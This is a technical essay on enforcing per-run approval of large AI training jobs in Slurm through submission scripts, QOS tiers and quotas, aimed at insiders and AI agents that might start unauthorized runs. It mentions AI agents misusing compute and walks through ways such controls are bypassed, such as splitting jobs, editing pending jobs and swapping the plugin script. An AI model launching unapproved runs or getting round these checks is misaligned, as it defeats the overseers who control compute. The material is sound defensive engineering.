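# Slurm submission plugins, QOS limits, account quotas and reservations as approval controls for large AI training jobs

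## How Slurm starts a job, and what approving a training run would require

Slurm is an open-source program that shares a computing cluster among its users. A cluster is a large set of computers (nodes) on a fast network. In a cluster for artificial intelligence, each node typically holds several graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training a model. Because more people want the GPUs than can have them at once, users submit requests instead of starting work directly on a node, and Slurm decides which request runs, when, and on which nodes. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists three functions: allocating nodes to users for a period of time, starting and monitoring work on those nodes, and managing the queue of waiting work.

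Slurm was developed at national laboratories, where limits on jobs kept one group from crowding out the rest. Those limits can also stop a job from starting. Companies that train large AI models might be able to use them to ensure that no large training run starts without approval, even when an employee wants to avoid asking. In security work, such an employee is called an *insider*, someone with legitimate access who may try to run something that nobody approved. Under *per-run approval*, a training run above a set size may start only after named people have agreed to that run.

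### One job, from request to running GPUs

Suppose a researcher wants 64 nodes with eight GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all, for two days. She writes a short script that starts her training program and hands it to Slurm:

```
sbatch --nodes=64 --gpus-per-node=8 --time=2-00:00:00 \
       --partition=train --account=vision --qos=large train.sh
```

A job is a request for processors for a stated time, along with the program to run on them. The command `sbatch` submits a script to run later, while `salloc` and `srun` request nodes to use as soon as they are free. All three send the request to `slurmctld`, the central Slurm program, which runs on a management node. The request includes the researcher's numeric user ID, which Slurm later uses to keep other people from starting work on her nodes.

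According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, slurmctld first calls the job_submit plugins, which a site can write itself and which can change or reject the request. It then checks that the options are valid for this user, for instance that the partition exists and that the request fits her limits. If the request fails, she gets an error code almost immediately. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* adds that slurmctld runs the plugins whichever command the user typed, and also on requests that arrive through slurmrestd, Slurm's web interface.

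If Slurm accepts a job, the user gets a job number and, usually, a place in the queue. slurmctld immediately tries to find nodes for the highest-priority job that can run, but for any other job it checks only that the job could run if the machine were empty. An accepted 512-GPU job may therefore wait for days. Some limits, such as a cap on one group's GPUs, depend on what other people are currently running. Slurm checks those limits again before a waiting job starts, and normally keeps a job that would exceed the cap in the queue until there is room under it.

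When the job's turn comes, slurmctld finds the nodes that could run it, and another plugin chooses among them. That plugin takes into account how the network connects the nodes, because GPUs that train one model together exchange data constantly. If too few nodes are free and the site allows preemption, Slurm can stop lower-priority jobs to make room.

Once the researcher has her nodes, Slurm can start the job. Each node runs a program called slurmd, which launches work there. The slurmd on the first node starts her script, which calls `srun` to run the training program on all 64 nodes. `srun` asks slurmctld for a job step, a piece of work inside the allocation, and receives a digitally signed credential listing the step's resources. It sends the credential and the training program's name to the first node, where slurmd checks the signature and forwards the request to the other nodes. A helper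 program on each node then switches to the researcher's user identity and starts the training program. The designers kept slurmctld out of this last stage to reduce its load.

Slurm does not examine what the program computes at any point on this path. It works with a number of GPUs, a duration, a user and the name of a program, so it cannot easily distinguish a 512-GPU weather simulation from a 512-GPU language model training run. The training code normally sits on a shared file system, and Slurm does not copy it to the nodes by default. The nodes read the code when the job starts, so its owner can edit it while the job waits in the queue.

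After two days the job reaches its time limit. Slurm sends the program a signal to stop, waits a configured number of seconds, and kills any processes still running. A training run that needs these 512 GPUs for 30 days therefore takes at least 15 jobs, each resuming from the state the previous one saved, and more if nodes fail. Slurm records these as separate jobs, which don't necessarily share a name, and has no entry for the run as a whole.

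### The labels on a request

Three options in the researcher's command decide which limits apply to her. A *partition* is a named group of nodes with its own rules, similar to a queue. In the sample cluster in SchedMD's user guide, the `debug` partition stops jobs after 30 minutes and the `batch` partition after 16 hours. An *account* is a group or project to which Slurm charges usage, not a user's login. A *QOS* (quality of service) is a named set of limits and priorities for jobs, and a site can restrict who may choose it.

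Slurm keeps users, accounts, limits and past usage in a database, which it reaches through a program called slurmdbd. An *association* is a record that links a cluster, an account, a user and optionally a partition. Quotas attach to associations, so the same researcher can have a large quota under the vision project and a small one under another. Each quota applies to a *TRES*, or trackable resource, which can be GPUs, processor cores, memory, nodes or anything else that Slurm can count and limit. A quota can also set a budget for GPU time, measured in GPU-minutes. If the researcher's 512-GPU job runs its full two days, or 2,880 minutes, it uses 512 × 2,880 = 1,474,560 GPU-minutes.

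Finally, a *reservation* holds nodes or other resources for named users, accounts or QOSs during a stated period. SchedMD lists reservations and limits by user or account among Slurm's optional plugins, so a site that wants them has to set them up.

### Where Slurm stands, and which AI developers run it

In December 2025 NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, bought SchedMD. SchedMD's notice that it was "joining forces with NVIDIA" accompanied a release announcement that month (Garey, 2025). NVIDIA promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. It also said that more than half of both the top 10 and the top 100 systems in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, use Slurm.

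Slurm's version numbers give the year and month of release. Jacobsen (2026), in *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, described a major release every six months, each supported for 18 months. Garey (2026) announced version 26.05 on 26 May 2026, and McMullan (2026) announced a maintenance release, 26.05.2, on 14 July. The next major version, 26.11, had a release candidate (a near-final version for testing) by 17 November. That day, NVIDIA's *Integrating QPUs into Supercomputing Centers Using Slurm HRES Plugins* (2026) presented one of 26.11's new features, a standard way to schedule quantum processors alongside ordinary ones.

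Many of AI companies' clusters never appear on the TOP500 list, so the TOP500 figure is a poor guide to those companies' use of Slurm. Other evidence is patchy. It is strongest for Meta, whose own researchers have published a detailed study of research clusters that run Slurm. For Mistral, the French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, the evidence comes from job advertisements. These are decent evidence that a company runs Slurm somewhere, but they give little reason to think that every large run goes through it.

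OpenAI and Anthropic use Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. OpenAI described scaling its Kubernetes clusters to 7,500 nodes in a 2021 engineering post. The public evidence for Anthropic is weaker and consists of a newsletter article about why Kubernetes is complicated. Either company may have changed systems since. Based on this evidence, Slurm's limits would directly affect some AI developers but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which are two of the most important.

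A company can also run Slurm and Kubernetes together. SchedMD's Slinky toolkit puts Slurm inside Kubernetes, and Microsoft's November 2026 guide, *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, describes a working installation. Kubernetes places and maintains the containers, and Slurm allocates the resources inside them. A Slurm rule then covers only the GPUs that Kubernetes has assigned to Slurm, and Kubernetes administrators can give other GPUs to other work. A separate component, Slurm Bridge, narrows this gap by scheduling Kubernetes workloads through Slurm, but only the workloads that someone has selected.

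### Why approve runs one by one

Companies ration GPUs because the chips are scarce and expensive. Requiring approval for individual training runs is meant to guard against a rarer danger, that a few people inside an AI company could train a powerful model for their own ends.

The research group Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI systems able to replace those people would remove that obstacle for anyone the systems obeyed. In one of the report's scenarios, a chief executive has the company's AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors until such systems reach the military. The scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared, and every audit along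 the way would have to miss the loyalty. But its early steps would take place on the company's own computers, directed by someone entitled to use them.

For that reason Forethought wants security that holds against "even the most senior insiders". Its suggestions include requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without guardrails, having separate teams for separate stages of development, and having more than one person review all code used in development. It also wants AI projects to tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. Requiring a second person to approve a large training job before it starts would fit well with these measures, but it would extend them, since Forethought proposes multi-party permissions for access to models, not for starting a run.

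Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, is a problem for any approval rule with a size threshold. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in their research. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing of the original training, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of ordinary work. Per-run approval is therefore a more plausible defence against secretly training a large new model than against quietly altering an old one.

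*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on AI agents that do research inside a company and misuse its computers, though it also mentions rogue employees. The paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, recommends that developers have robust tools to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute", for instance by starting unauthorized training runs, by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. These tools might include monitoring and compute limits on experiments, and they should withstand models that try to get around them. Developers should also have a plan for restricting an agent's access or shutting it down if its activity looks suspicious.

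This is a recommendation to detect unauthorized runs. Detection doesn't delay legitimate work, and an alarm on the second day of a month-long run leaves four weeks to cancel it. But a monitor can identify an unauthorized run only if someone keeps a record of the authorized ones. A company with such a record has already done much of the work of per-run approval. It could have the scheduler check the record before starting a job, and then a missed alarm would matter less.

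Neither method achieves much if the approval is only a formality. Clymer and colleagues cite a 2024 call by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval, and they note that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". The criteria are also unclear for training runs. A manager can formally approve every request without reading it, and the scheduler will handle those runs the same way as runs that were carefully reviewed.

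*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, raises the same concern as Forethought, that power could build up unnoticed inside an AI company. It recommends tiered access to the most advanced internal systems and two bodies to oversee their use. These recommendations concern the use of models inside the company more than the training of new ones, but the members of such an oversight body would be an obvious choice to approve large training runs.

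The main argument against requiring approval is that it would slow research. Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity, and expects the more efficient ones to be more likely to last under pressure. Jobs on a large cluster fail at all hours. If every restart had to wait for a manager's approval, even at night, researchers would press for exemptions within weeks and would probably get them.

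### Five tests for a control

Whether a Slurm control amounts to per-run approval depends on five questions.

1. Does every large job pass through it? The job_submit code runs on every submission, which is a good start. But an insider may ask for 64 one-node jobs in place of one 64-node job and connect them over the network. SchedMD also warns that some parallel programs start their tasks over SSH, a tool for remote login, "outside of Slurm's monitoring or control".

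2. Does it bind the approval to one run? Permission for a user or an account settles who may run something large, and leaves open what they run. To bind an approval to a run, a company would have to tie it to particular code and data and to a ceiling on GPU time. Slurm can count the GPU time. Something else would have to vouch for the code and the data.

3. Does it cover later changes? Users can alter a job after they have submitted it. Slurm passes such changes to a second function in the plugin, separate from the one that handles new submissions, and a site can leave that second function empty. The training code on the shared file system can change as well, without any message to Slurm.

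4. Does it survive restarts? A month-long run will stop and start many times, and the approval has to follow it without also covering a second, different model. Slurm's own identifiers are little help. As Jacobsen explains, a job keeps its number when Slurm puts it back in the queue, while a newer identifier, the SLUID, changes each time the job runs. When the researcher submits the next two-day job of the same run, both are new.

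5. Who can switch it off? The controls consist of configuration files, scripts and database records, and people with enough privilege in Slurm, or on the machine where slurmctld runs, can edit them. Forethought sees "a real risk" that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. In a company, the administrators who maintain the Slurm configuration may well report to that leader.

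## A submission script that rejects large jobs without an approval

The job_submit plugin is a natural place for an approval rule because slurmctld runs it on every new request before the job enters the queue. Suppose a company requires an approval number for any job over 1,024 GPUs, which is 128 nodes at eight GPUs per node. The researcher can submit her 64-node job without one, but if she wants 256 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs, she has to get a number first and include it in her request.

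A site can write the rule in C or in Lua, a small scripting language. SchedMD generally recommends Lua, which is simpler to write and maintain. The site names the Lua plugin in slurm.conf, Slurm's main configuration file, and saves a script called `job_submit.lua` in the same directory. Slurm runs only one such script, so the approval rule must share a file with the site's other submission rules, such as one that fills in a default time limit. Anyone who may edit the file to change those rules can also edit the approval rule.

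### What slurmctld passes to the script

The script must define two functions. slurmctld calls `slurm_job_submit` for a new request and `slurm_job_modify` for a change to an existing job. The first function receives a description of the requested job, a list of the partitions open to the user, and the numeric ID of the user who sent the request. It can read and change fields in the description, then returns a code. `slurm.SUCCESS` passes the request to Slurm's own checks. `slurm.ERROR`, or one of Slurm's more specific error codes, rejects it, and the user sees any message the script has prepared.

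The script checks requests from `sbatch`, `salloc`, `srun` and slurmrestd, though the job descriptions it receives from them differ a little. Only `sbatch` sends the user's environment variables, so an approval number stored in one would not work for `salloc`. The job's comment is a better place for it, because all four can fill this free-text field.

To tie an approval to one piece of work, the site's script could compare the text of the batch script with an approved copy. The Lua plugin makes that text available to the site's script, as its source code shows (Auble, 2010, *job_submit_lua.c*). But a batch script usually does little more than start the training program, so the comparison would still succeed if someone had rewritten the program.

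### Measuring the size of a request

A rule about 1,024 GPUs needs a number of GPUs, and the description often doesn't contain one. slurmctld calls the script before it fills in defaults, so any value the user left out is empty or holds a special "no value" code. There are also several ways to ask for the same GPUs. When a Swedish administrator asked SchedMD where a GPU request ends up, in a support ticket (Öhman, *Where does --gpus=X flag show up in job_descriptor?*, 2020), the company's engineer listed four possible fields. Each of the following requests is for 2,048 GPUs:

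| Request | Field with the GPUs | What the script must multiply |
|---|---|---|
| `--gpus=2048` | `tres_per_job` | nothing |
| `--nodes=256 --gpus-per-node=8` | `tres_per_node` | GPUs by nodes |
| `--ntasks=2048 --gpus-per-task=1` | `tres_per_task` | GPUs by tasks |
| `--nodes=256 --sockets-per-node=2 --gpus-per-socket=4` | `tres_per_socket` | GPUs by sockets and nodes |

(A task is one process of a parallel program, and a socket is the slot on a circuit board that holds a processor.)

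Administrators get this wrong even when no insider is trying to fool them. In *Getting --gpus -request in job_submit.lua*, a 2020 thread on the slurm-users mailing list, an administrator described a script that checked the older `--gres` option for GPUs and chose a QOS and partition accordingly. He then began telling people to type `--gpus=1` because it was simpler, and found that the script no longer detected their GPUs. In an approval script, the same oversight would let a job of any size through. Another administrator, in *Enforcing relative resource restrictions in submission script* (2024), wanted to cap the memory and processor cores that a job could take per GPU, and called checking every possible combination of options a "rabbit hole".

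It is safer to accept one form of GPU request and reject the rest. TensorWave, which rents out GPU clusters, gives its customers an example in *Job Submission Lua Plugin*. The script accepts a job only if the GPU field is exactly `gres/gpu:8`, which `--gpus-per-node=8` produces, so it rejects a request for six GPUs per node or for none. It doesn't check the number of nodes, so it doesn't limit a job's total size.

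Requiring one form also helps when Slurm changes. SchedMD notes that the available fields occasionally vary between versions, and in Auble's code a field that Slurm doesn't recognise reads as empty. If an upgrade renamed the GPU field, a script that rejected only large values would let every job through, while one that required an explicit value would reject every job, which administrators would notice within minutes.

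### The script

The company keeps its approvals in a small text file on the machine that runs slurmctld. Each line has an approval number, the user's numeric ID, the account, the largest permitted number of nodes and an expiry time in seconds since 1970:

```
2291 50017 vision 256 1798761600
```

This line lets user 50017 run jobs of up to 256 nodes under the vision account until the end of 2026. The researcher adds `--comment=approval=2291` to her command. The script below is a sketch of the logic, and a site would have to test it on its own version of Slurm.

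```lua
local LIST = "/etc/slurm/approvals"

local function refuse(message)
  slurm.log_user(message)
  return slurm.ERROR
end

local function approved(number, job)
  local file = io.open(LIST)
  if not file then return false end
  local found = false
  for line in file:lines() do
    local id, user, account, nodes, expiry =
      line:match("^(%d+) (%d+) (%S+) (%d+) (%d+)$")
    if id == number and tonumber(user) == job.user_id
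       and account == job.account
       and job.max_nodes <= tonumber(nodes)
       and os.time() < tonumber(expiry) then
      found = true
    end
  end
  file:close()
  return found
end

function slurm_job_submit(job, partitions, submitter)
  -- Step 1: accept only one way of stating the size
  if job.max_nodes == slurm.NO_VAL or job.max_nodes < 1
     or job.het_job_offset ~= slurm.NO_VAL
     or not string.match(job.tres_per_node or "", "^gres/gpu:%d+$") then
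    return refuse("State the size with --nodes and --gpus-per-node")
  end
  for _, f in ipairs({"tres_per_job", "tres_per_socket", "tres_per_task"}) do
    if string.find(job[f] or "", "gpu") then
      return refuse("Request GPUs only with --gpus-per-node")
    end
  end

  -- Step 2: let small jobs pass
  if job.max_nodes * 8 <= 1024 then return slurm.SUCCESS end

  -- Step 3: look for a valid approval
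  local number = string.match(job.comment or "", "^approval=(%d+)$")
  if number and approved(number, job) then return slurm.SUCCESS end
  return refuse("Jobs above 1,024 GPUs need a valid approval number")
end

function slurm_job_modify(job, current, partitions, modifier)
  -- Step 4: freeze whatever the approval depended on
  if job.min_nodes ~= slurm.NO_VAL or job.max_nodes ~= slurm.NO_VAL then
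    return refuse("Cancel the job and submit it again")
  end
  for _, f in ipairs({"tres_per_node", "tres_per_job", "tres_per_socket",
                      "tres_per_task", "comment", "account", "work_dir"}) do
    if job[f] then return refuse("Cancel the job and submit it again") end
  end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

Step 1 rejects any job that doesn't specify a maximum node count and the number of GPUs per node. The test on `het_job_offset` excludes heterogeneous jobs, which consist of several components with different requirements that Slurm starts together. slurmctld passes the script one component at a time, so two components of 128 nodes each would pass separately and then run as one job of 2,048 GPUs.

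Step 2 counts eight GPUs for every node, even if the user asked for fewer, because a user who requests exclusive use of her nodes may get all of their GPUs regardless of the number she typed. This overstates the size of some jobs. With a cap on nodes, the limit holds even if the script misinterprets the other options.

The approval number in step 3 doesn't need to be secret. If a colleague copies 2291 from the researcher's job, the script rejects the colleague's job because the line in the approvals file also names the researcher's user ID. The researcher also has to state her account explicitly, because the account field is empty if she relies on the default. If the approvals file is missing, the script rejects large jobs and lets small ones through.

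The approval number can be reused, so with the current list she could submit ten 256-node jobs on one approval, or train a second model with it next week. Auble's plugin gives the script a table of all the jobs that slurmctld currently holds, including their comments, so the script could refuse a number that another job was already using. But then she couldn't queue the next two-day job of the same run in advance. A budget of GPU time would suit a long run better, but this script can't track one. The script also doesn't add up separate jobs. Two 128-node jobs both pass step 2, and a job array, which creates many similar jobs from one request, makes it easy to submit a hundred of them, so preventing this requires a limit on a user's total across jobs.

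### Changes after submission

Without step 4, an insider could submit a one-node job and enlarge it while it waited. Slurm's `scontrol` command lets users alter many of a job's fields, including the number of nodes, the GPUs, the partition, the account, the QOS and the comment, according to Ubuntu's *scontrol* manual page. Slurm already lets only administrators raise a job's time limit, and a running job can give up nodes but not gain them.

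When a user changes a submitted job, `slurm_job_modify` receives the existing job record and a description with only the fields being changed, so reusing the submission check is risky. TensorWave's example reuses it, so it rejects any change that doesn't restate the request for eight GPUs, even a new job name. The opposite mistake, a modify function that always returns success, is probably more common and is much worse for an approval rule.

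The working directory is on the frozen list because a user can change it while the job is pending. If the batch script starts `train.py` by a relative path, changing the directory can make the job run a different `train.py`. Freezing the field prevents this, but the user can still edit the original file.

The manual also describes `scontrol requeue`, which puts a running or finished batch job back in the queue. Requeuing is neither a submission nor a modification as the plugin interface defines them, so the script would not recheck the approval's expiry date.

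### Holding a job instead of rejecting it

The script could also accept a large job and hold it until someone with authority had reviewed it. The approver would then be deciding on a specific job with its final size and settings, and could read its batch script with `scontrol write batch_script`, which works for administrators and operators.

A submission script should be able to hold a job by setting its priority to zero and returning success. An undated change note in a copy of Slurm's code at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, BSC's *job_submit*, describes this method and adds that Slurm marks the hold as one that the user may not release. Jin found in *Make a job pending in the plugin* (2024) that returning Slurm's error code for a pending job, which a programmer might try first, makes Slurm reject the submission.

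That mark matters because Slurm has two kinds of hold. When an administrator uses `scontrol hold`, only an administrator can release the job. `scontrol uhold` places a hold that the job's owner can lift, and owners can also lift holds they placed themselves. Another code change, Jette's *Return error on user job release of admin hold*, makes Slurm return a "permission denied" error when an ordinary user tries to release an administrator's hold. Because the note about plugins has no date, a site should check which kind of hold its own version produces. The check should include a job that the user submitted on hold, in case Slurm treats that hold as the user's own.

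Whether account coordinators can release the plugin's hold also needs testing. According to the manual, only an administrator can release a hold set by an administrator, but *On the ability of coordinators*, a 2023 mailing-list post by Rob, describes a coordinator holding and releasing other people's jobs within an account. If coordinators can also release the plugin's hold, a project leader who is a coordinator could approve the project's own runs.

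Holding also requires someone with administrator rights to act on every large job, including each restart of a run approved weeks ago. One person can release a job, so a company that wants two approvers has to collect both decisions somewhere else. A list of approvals that covers a whole run therefore seems more workable day to day, though it identifies the work less exactly.

### When the script fails or is slow

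An approval rule should refuse large jobs when it breaks. Slurm's behaviour depends on how the script breaks:

| Failure | What Slurm does | A large job without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The script is invalid when slurmctld starts | slurmctld refuses to start | cannot start |
| Someone breaks or deletes the script while slurmctld runs | It keeps using the last working version | cannot start |
| The script hits an error while checking a job | It rejects the job | cannot start |
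| The function returns something other than a number | It accepts the job | passes |
| slurm.conf no longer names a plugin | It skips the check | passes |

The behavior in the fourth row can make a script accept jobs it was meant to reject. When the return value isn't a number, Auble's code writes a message to the log and treats the result as success, so `return false` accepts the job. Misspelling the name of an error code has the same effect, because Lua treats an unknown name as `nil`. Tests will catch these errors only if they include jobs that should be rejected.

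The second row is safer, but it can hide a problem for a long time. Suppose an administrator makes a typo in the script. slurmctld logs an error and keeps using the old version. Three weeks later the machine restarts at night, and slurmctld won't start. The on-call engineer can get the cluster running again fastest by deleting the plugin's name from slurm.conf, which creates the situation in the fifth row. A planned reload is less dangerous because, since version 23.11, `scontrol reconfigure` starts new copies of Slurm's programs and keeps the old ones if the new ones fail.

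The script's speed also matters for security. In *job_submit.c* (Jette, 2010), slurmctld locks its records of the configuration, jobs, nodes and partitions against changes before it runs the plugins. The Lua plugin also handles only one request at a time. SchedMD warns that a running script therefore blocks most of what slurmctld could otherwise do in parallel. If the script queried an approval database over the network and each query took two seconds, 1,000 submissions would take over half an hour, and scheduling would stall for everyone. An insider could cause this deliberately, or a badly written program could cause it by accident, by sending large requests with invented approval numbers.

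The script reads approvals from a local list so that slurmctld never waits for the network. A separate program can query the database once a minute and write the current approvals to the file. It should write a complete new file and then swap it in, so the script never reads a partial list. With this setup, a withdrawn approval stays valid for up to a minute.

The script has to open the approvals file on every check, as the sketch does, because Slurm rereads `job_submit.lua` only when that script's modification time moves forward. Loading the approvals once, at the top of the script, would be slightly faster, but a change to the approvals file wouldn't trigger a reload, and the script would keep accepting approvals that the company had withdrawn.

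### Checks that run in the user's own command

Another kind of Slurm plugin, cli_filter, avoids the locking problem by running inside the user's `sbatch`, `salloc` or `srun` command, before anything reaches slurmctld. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* recommends it for slow work such as quota checks. The plugin also gives a site all of the user's options in one consistent form. SchedMD's engineer suggested it to Öhman for complicated GPU policies, but called the resulting limits "soft".

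Users can bypass client-side checks because they control the program that applies them. SchedMD warns that a user can get around the filter by giving the command a different slurm.conf with the filter turned off. A program that submits jobs through slurmrestd doesn't run these commands at all. SchedMD's 2017 slides, *cli filter*, extend the warning to wrapper scripts, which some sites use in place of `sbatch`. A client-side check is still useful because it can tell a researcher immediately that a 256-node job needs an approval number, and it can run a slow lookup to see whether she has one. The job_submit script then has to repeat the check, because only a server-side check can stop someone who wants to avoid it.

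Other schedulers also run submission checks either on the user's side or on the server. In IBM's LSF, the `esub` program runs on the machine where the user submits the job, so it resembles cli_filter and needs a server-side check as well. PBS, another widely used scheduler, runs its submission hooks inside its server, as Slurm does with job_submit. PBS also has a hook that runs just before a job starts, which is a better time to check approval than submission because the approval may have lapsed during days of waiting.

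### Write access to the script

On TensorWave's hosted clusters, the customer edits the rule in a file called `/mnt/customer/job_submit.lua`. Anyone on the customer's staff who can write to that file can raise the limit from 1,024 GPUs to a million, or add an exception for one user ID. Damaging the file may also disable the rule. TensorWave warns that if a script fails to load, the cluster may use the last working version or may do nothing at submission time, in which case every job passes. The log in TensorWave's example goes to the same directory, so the same person may be able to edit it too.

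TensorWave tells customers to run `scontrol reconfigure`, an administrator command, after editing the script. This step shouldn't count as a second safeguard on an ordinary Slurm installation, because slurmctld automatically loads the edited script at the next submission.

A company that runs its own cluster can do better by making the script and the approvals list writable only by a deployment system, requiring two people to review each change, and having the system restore the approved version regularly. Restoring the script may not be enough, however, because slurmctld ignores a file with an older timestamp than the version it is running until someone restarts or reconfigures it. Suppose an insider with temporary access replaces the script and submits a job so that slurmctld loads the new version. If the deployment system then restores the original script with its original timestamp, slurmctld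 keeps running the insider's version, even though an auditor would find the file on disk identical to the approved copy. The deployment system should therefore give the restored file a current timestamp, then submit a large job without an approval to check that slurmctld rejects it.

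## A quality-of-service tier for approved runs

Limits set in Slurm's database can apply to the total across separate jobs, which the approval script can't add up. A company can attach these limits to a QOS, keep most people on a tier with a low limit, and give someone access to a higher tier only after approving a run.

Suppose the cluster has 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each, or 8,192 in total, and the company now wants to require approval for any job above 256 GPUs. The researcher's 512-GPU job is over that threshold, so she needs a tier called `large`, which allows jobs of up to 2,048 GPUs.

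### Creating the tiers

An administrator sets up the tiers with `sacctmgr`, the command that edits Slurm's database. According to SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*, every new cluster starts with one QOS, `normal`, which can serve as the ordinary tier.

```
sacctmgr add qos everyone
sacctmgr modify qos everyone set \
    MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=512 Flags=DenyOnLimit

sacctmgr modify qos normal set \
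    MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=256 Flags=DenyOnLimit

sacctmgr add qos large
sacctmgr modify qos large set \
    MinTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=257 MaxTRESPerJob=gres/gpu=2048 \
    MaxTRESPerUser=gres/gpu=2048 GrpTRES=gres/gpu=2048 \
    MaxWall=2-00:00:00 Flags=DenyOnLimit,OverPartQOS

sacctmgr modify account vision set qos=normal defaultqos=normal
```

Users never ask for `everyone`. It is a *partition QOS*, which an administrator attaches to partitions in slurm.conf so that its limits apply to every job there, whichever QOS the job itself uses:

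```
AccountingStorageEnforce=limits,qos
AccountingStorageTRES=gres/gpu
PartitionName=DEFAULT QOS=everyone
PartitionName=train Nodes=node[0001-1024]
```

The first line turns on enforcement of the limits. The second makes Slurm count GPUs, which it doesn't do by default. The third attaches `everyone` to every partition defined below it.

| Setting | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `MaxTRESPerJob` | The most GPUs that one job may have |
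| `MaxTRESPerUser` | The most GPUs that one user's running jobs under this QOS may have together |
| `GrpTRES` | The most GPUs that all running jobs under this QOS may have together, whoever owns them |
| `MinTRESPerJob` | The fewest GPUs that a job may request |
| `MaxWall` | The longest time a job may run |
| `DenyOnLimit` | Slurm rejects a job that could never fit the limits, where it would otherwise queue it |
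| `OverPartQOS` | The limits of the job's own QOS take precedence over those of the partition QOS |

The minimum keeps people with access to `large` from running small jobs there. Without it, a tier for approved runs would attract everyday work, because a QOS can also give its jobs higher priority and let them stop jobs in other tiers.

Once the company has approved the researcher's run, an administrator gives her the tier. If her login is `ines`, the command is:

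```
sacctmgr modify user where name=ines account=vision set qos+=large
```

SchedMD's *sacctmgr* manual explains that `+=` adds a QOS to a user's QOS list, `-=` removes one and `=` replaces the whole list. Users inherit their account's QOS list by default. If the administrator added `large` to the vision account by mistake, anyone in the project who inherited its list could run 2,048-GPU jobs.

Changes to limits reach slurmctld immediately, but SchedMD's *Resource Limits* says that lowering a limit doesn't cancel jobs already running. If the company withdraws approval for a run, an administrator has to cancel the current job as well as lower the limit. A job left running by mistake will still end when it reaches the two-day `MaxWall`.

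### Which limit applies

Several of these limits can cover the same job. SchedMD gives the order in which Slurm consults them:

1. the partition QOS
2. the job's own QOS
3. the user's association
4. the account's association, then those of any accounts above it
5. the association for the whole cluster
6. the partition's own limits in slurm.conf

Slurm takes each limit from the first level that defines it, even if a later level is stricter. In SchedMD's example, the partition QOS allows 20 running jobs and sets no limit on submitted jobs, while the user's association allows four running and 50 submitted. The user can therefore run 20 jobs and submit 50.

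`large` has the `OverPartQOS` flag to swap the first two levels. Without it, the 512-GPU limit in `everyone` would take precedence over the researcher's 2,048-GPU limit in `large`. The flag only changes the order, so `large` also has to define its own `MaxTRESPerUser`. If that field were blank, Slurm would still apply the 512-GPU limit from `everyone`.

A blank field in a QOS doesn't override a limit set in another QOS, though it is easily mistaken for "no limit". In *Partition QOS not taking Precedence*, Kovanda (2022), an administrator at the University of Denver, explained that he wanted to exempt a researcher from the usual limits on four nodes the researcher owned. Kovanda attached an empty QOS to the researcher's partition, but the limits of the `normal` QOS still applied there. SchedMD's engineers told him to enter a large number for each limit he wanted to override.

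Kovanda's next test showed that Slurm counts a job's usage under both the partition QOS and the job's own QOS. When the researcher filled his own nodes, those jobs also used up his allowance of 128 processor cores under `normal`, and his jobs in the general partition had to wait. The approved run would have the same problem. While the 2,048-GPU job is running, the researcher who submitted it is far above the 512-GPU limit in `everyone`, so even a one-GPU debugging job under `normal` would wait for days. The company could avoid this with a small debugging tier that has `OverPartQOS` and its own cap of, say, eight GPUs per user.

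Run times and node counts are exceptions to the order. A partition's maximum time and its minimum and maximum numbers of nodes apply even when a QOS sets looser limits, unless the job's QOS has a flag that lifts them (`PartitionTimeLimit`, `PartitionMaxNodes` or `PartitionMinNodes`). If the company sets `MaxNodes=32` on the `train` partition and gives the `large` QOS the `PartitionMaxNodes` flag, jobs under any other tier are limited to 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs. The limit also covers a tier that an administrator later creates and forgets to limit.

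SchedMD documented this exception after an administrator at an American atmospheric research organisation found that a user's time limit did not take precedence over the partition's, contrary to Slurm's published order (Matthews, 2018, *How to Override partition or QoS limits for specific user/account pairs*). SchedMD's engineer tested it and replied that Slurm behaved as documented. The next day he ran more tests and found that, because of a bug, Slurm had not enforced any time limits on associations since at least version 16.05, released in 2016. For well over a year, administrators had been able to set those limits and see them in the database, but the limits had no effect on any job.

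Group limits, whose names begin with `Grp`, are the other exception. Within the hierarchy of associations, a strict group limit on an account still applies when one of its users has a looser limit. But a QOS can override the account's limit because QOS limits come earlier in the order.

### How a generous tier overrides a project's quota

Suppose the vision account has a strict quota of 512 GPUs:

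```
sacctmgr modify account vision set GrpTRES=gres/gpu=512
```

The researcher submits a 2,048-GPU job under `large`. What happens depends on the group limit in that tier:

| `GrpTRES` in `large` | Limit that Slurm applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| blank | vision's 512 | Slurm rejects the job |
| 2,048 | the tier's 2,048 | The job can run, at four times vision's quota |
| 8,192 | the tier's 8,192 | Four people in vision with access to the tier could each run such a job and fill the cluster, at 16 times the quota |

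Slurm's code follows the same rule. The check in Jette's *acct_policy.c* (2008) skips an association's limit on a resource if a QOS has set the corresponding limit. It also skips any limit that an administrator has overridden for that job.

Stanford used this behaviour deliberately. Thiell (2016), in *Different per-account TRES limits in different QoS*, described a QOS whose group limit matched the whole cluster, so people could run low-priority jobs beyond their account's quota. It worked, but those jobs still counted towards the account's usage, so when someone in the account submitted an urgent job under another QOS, Slurm held it because the account was over quota, even though it could have displaced the low-priority jobs. In the vision project, the researcher's approved run would hold up her colleagues' ordinary jobs in the same way.

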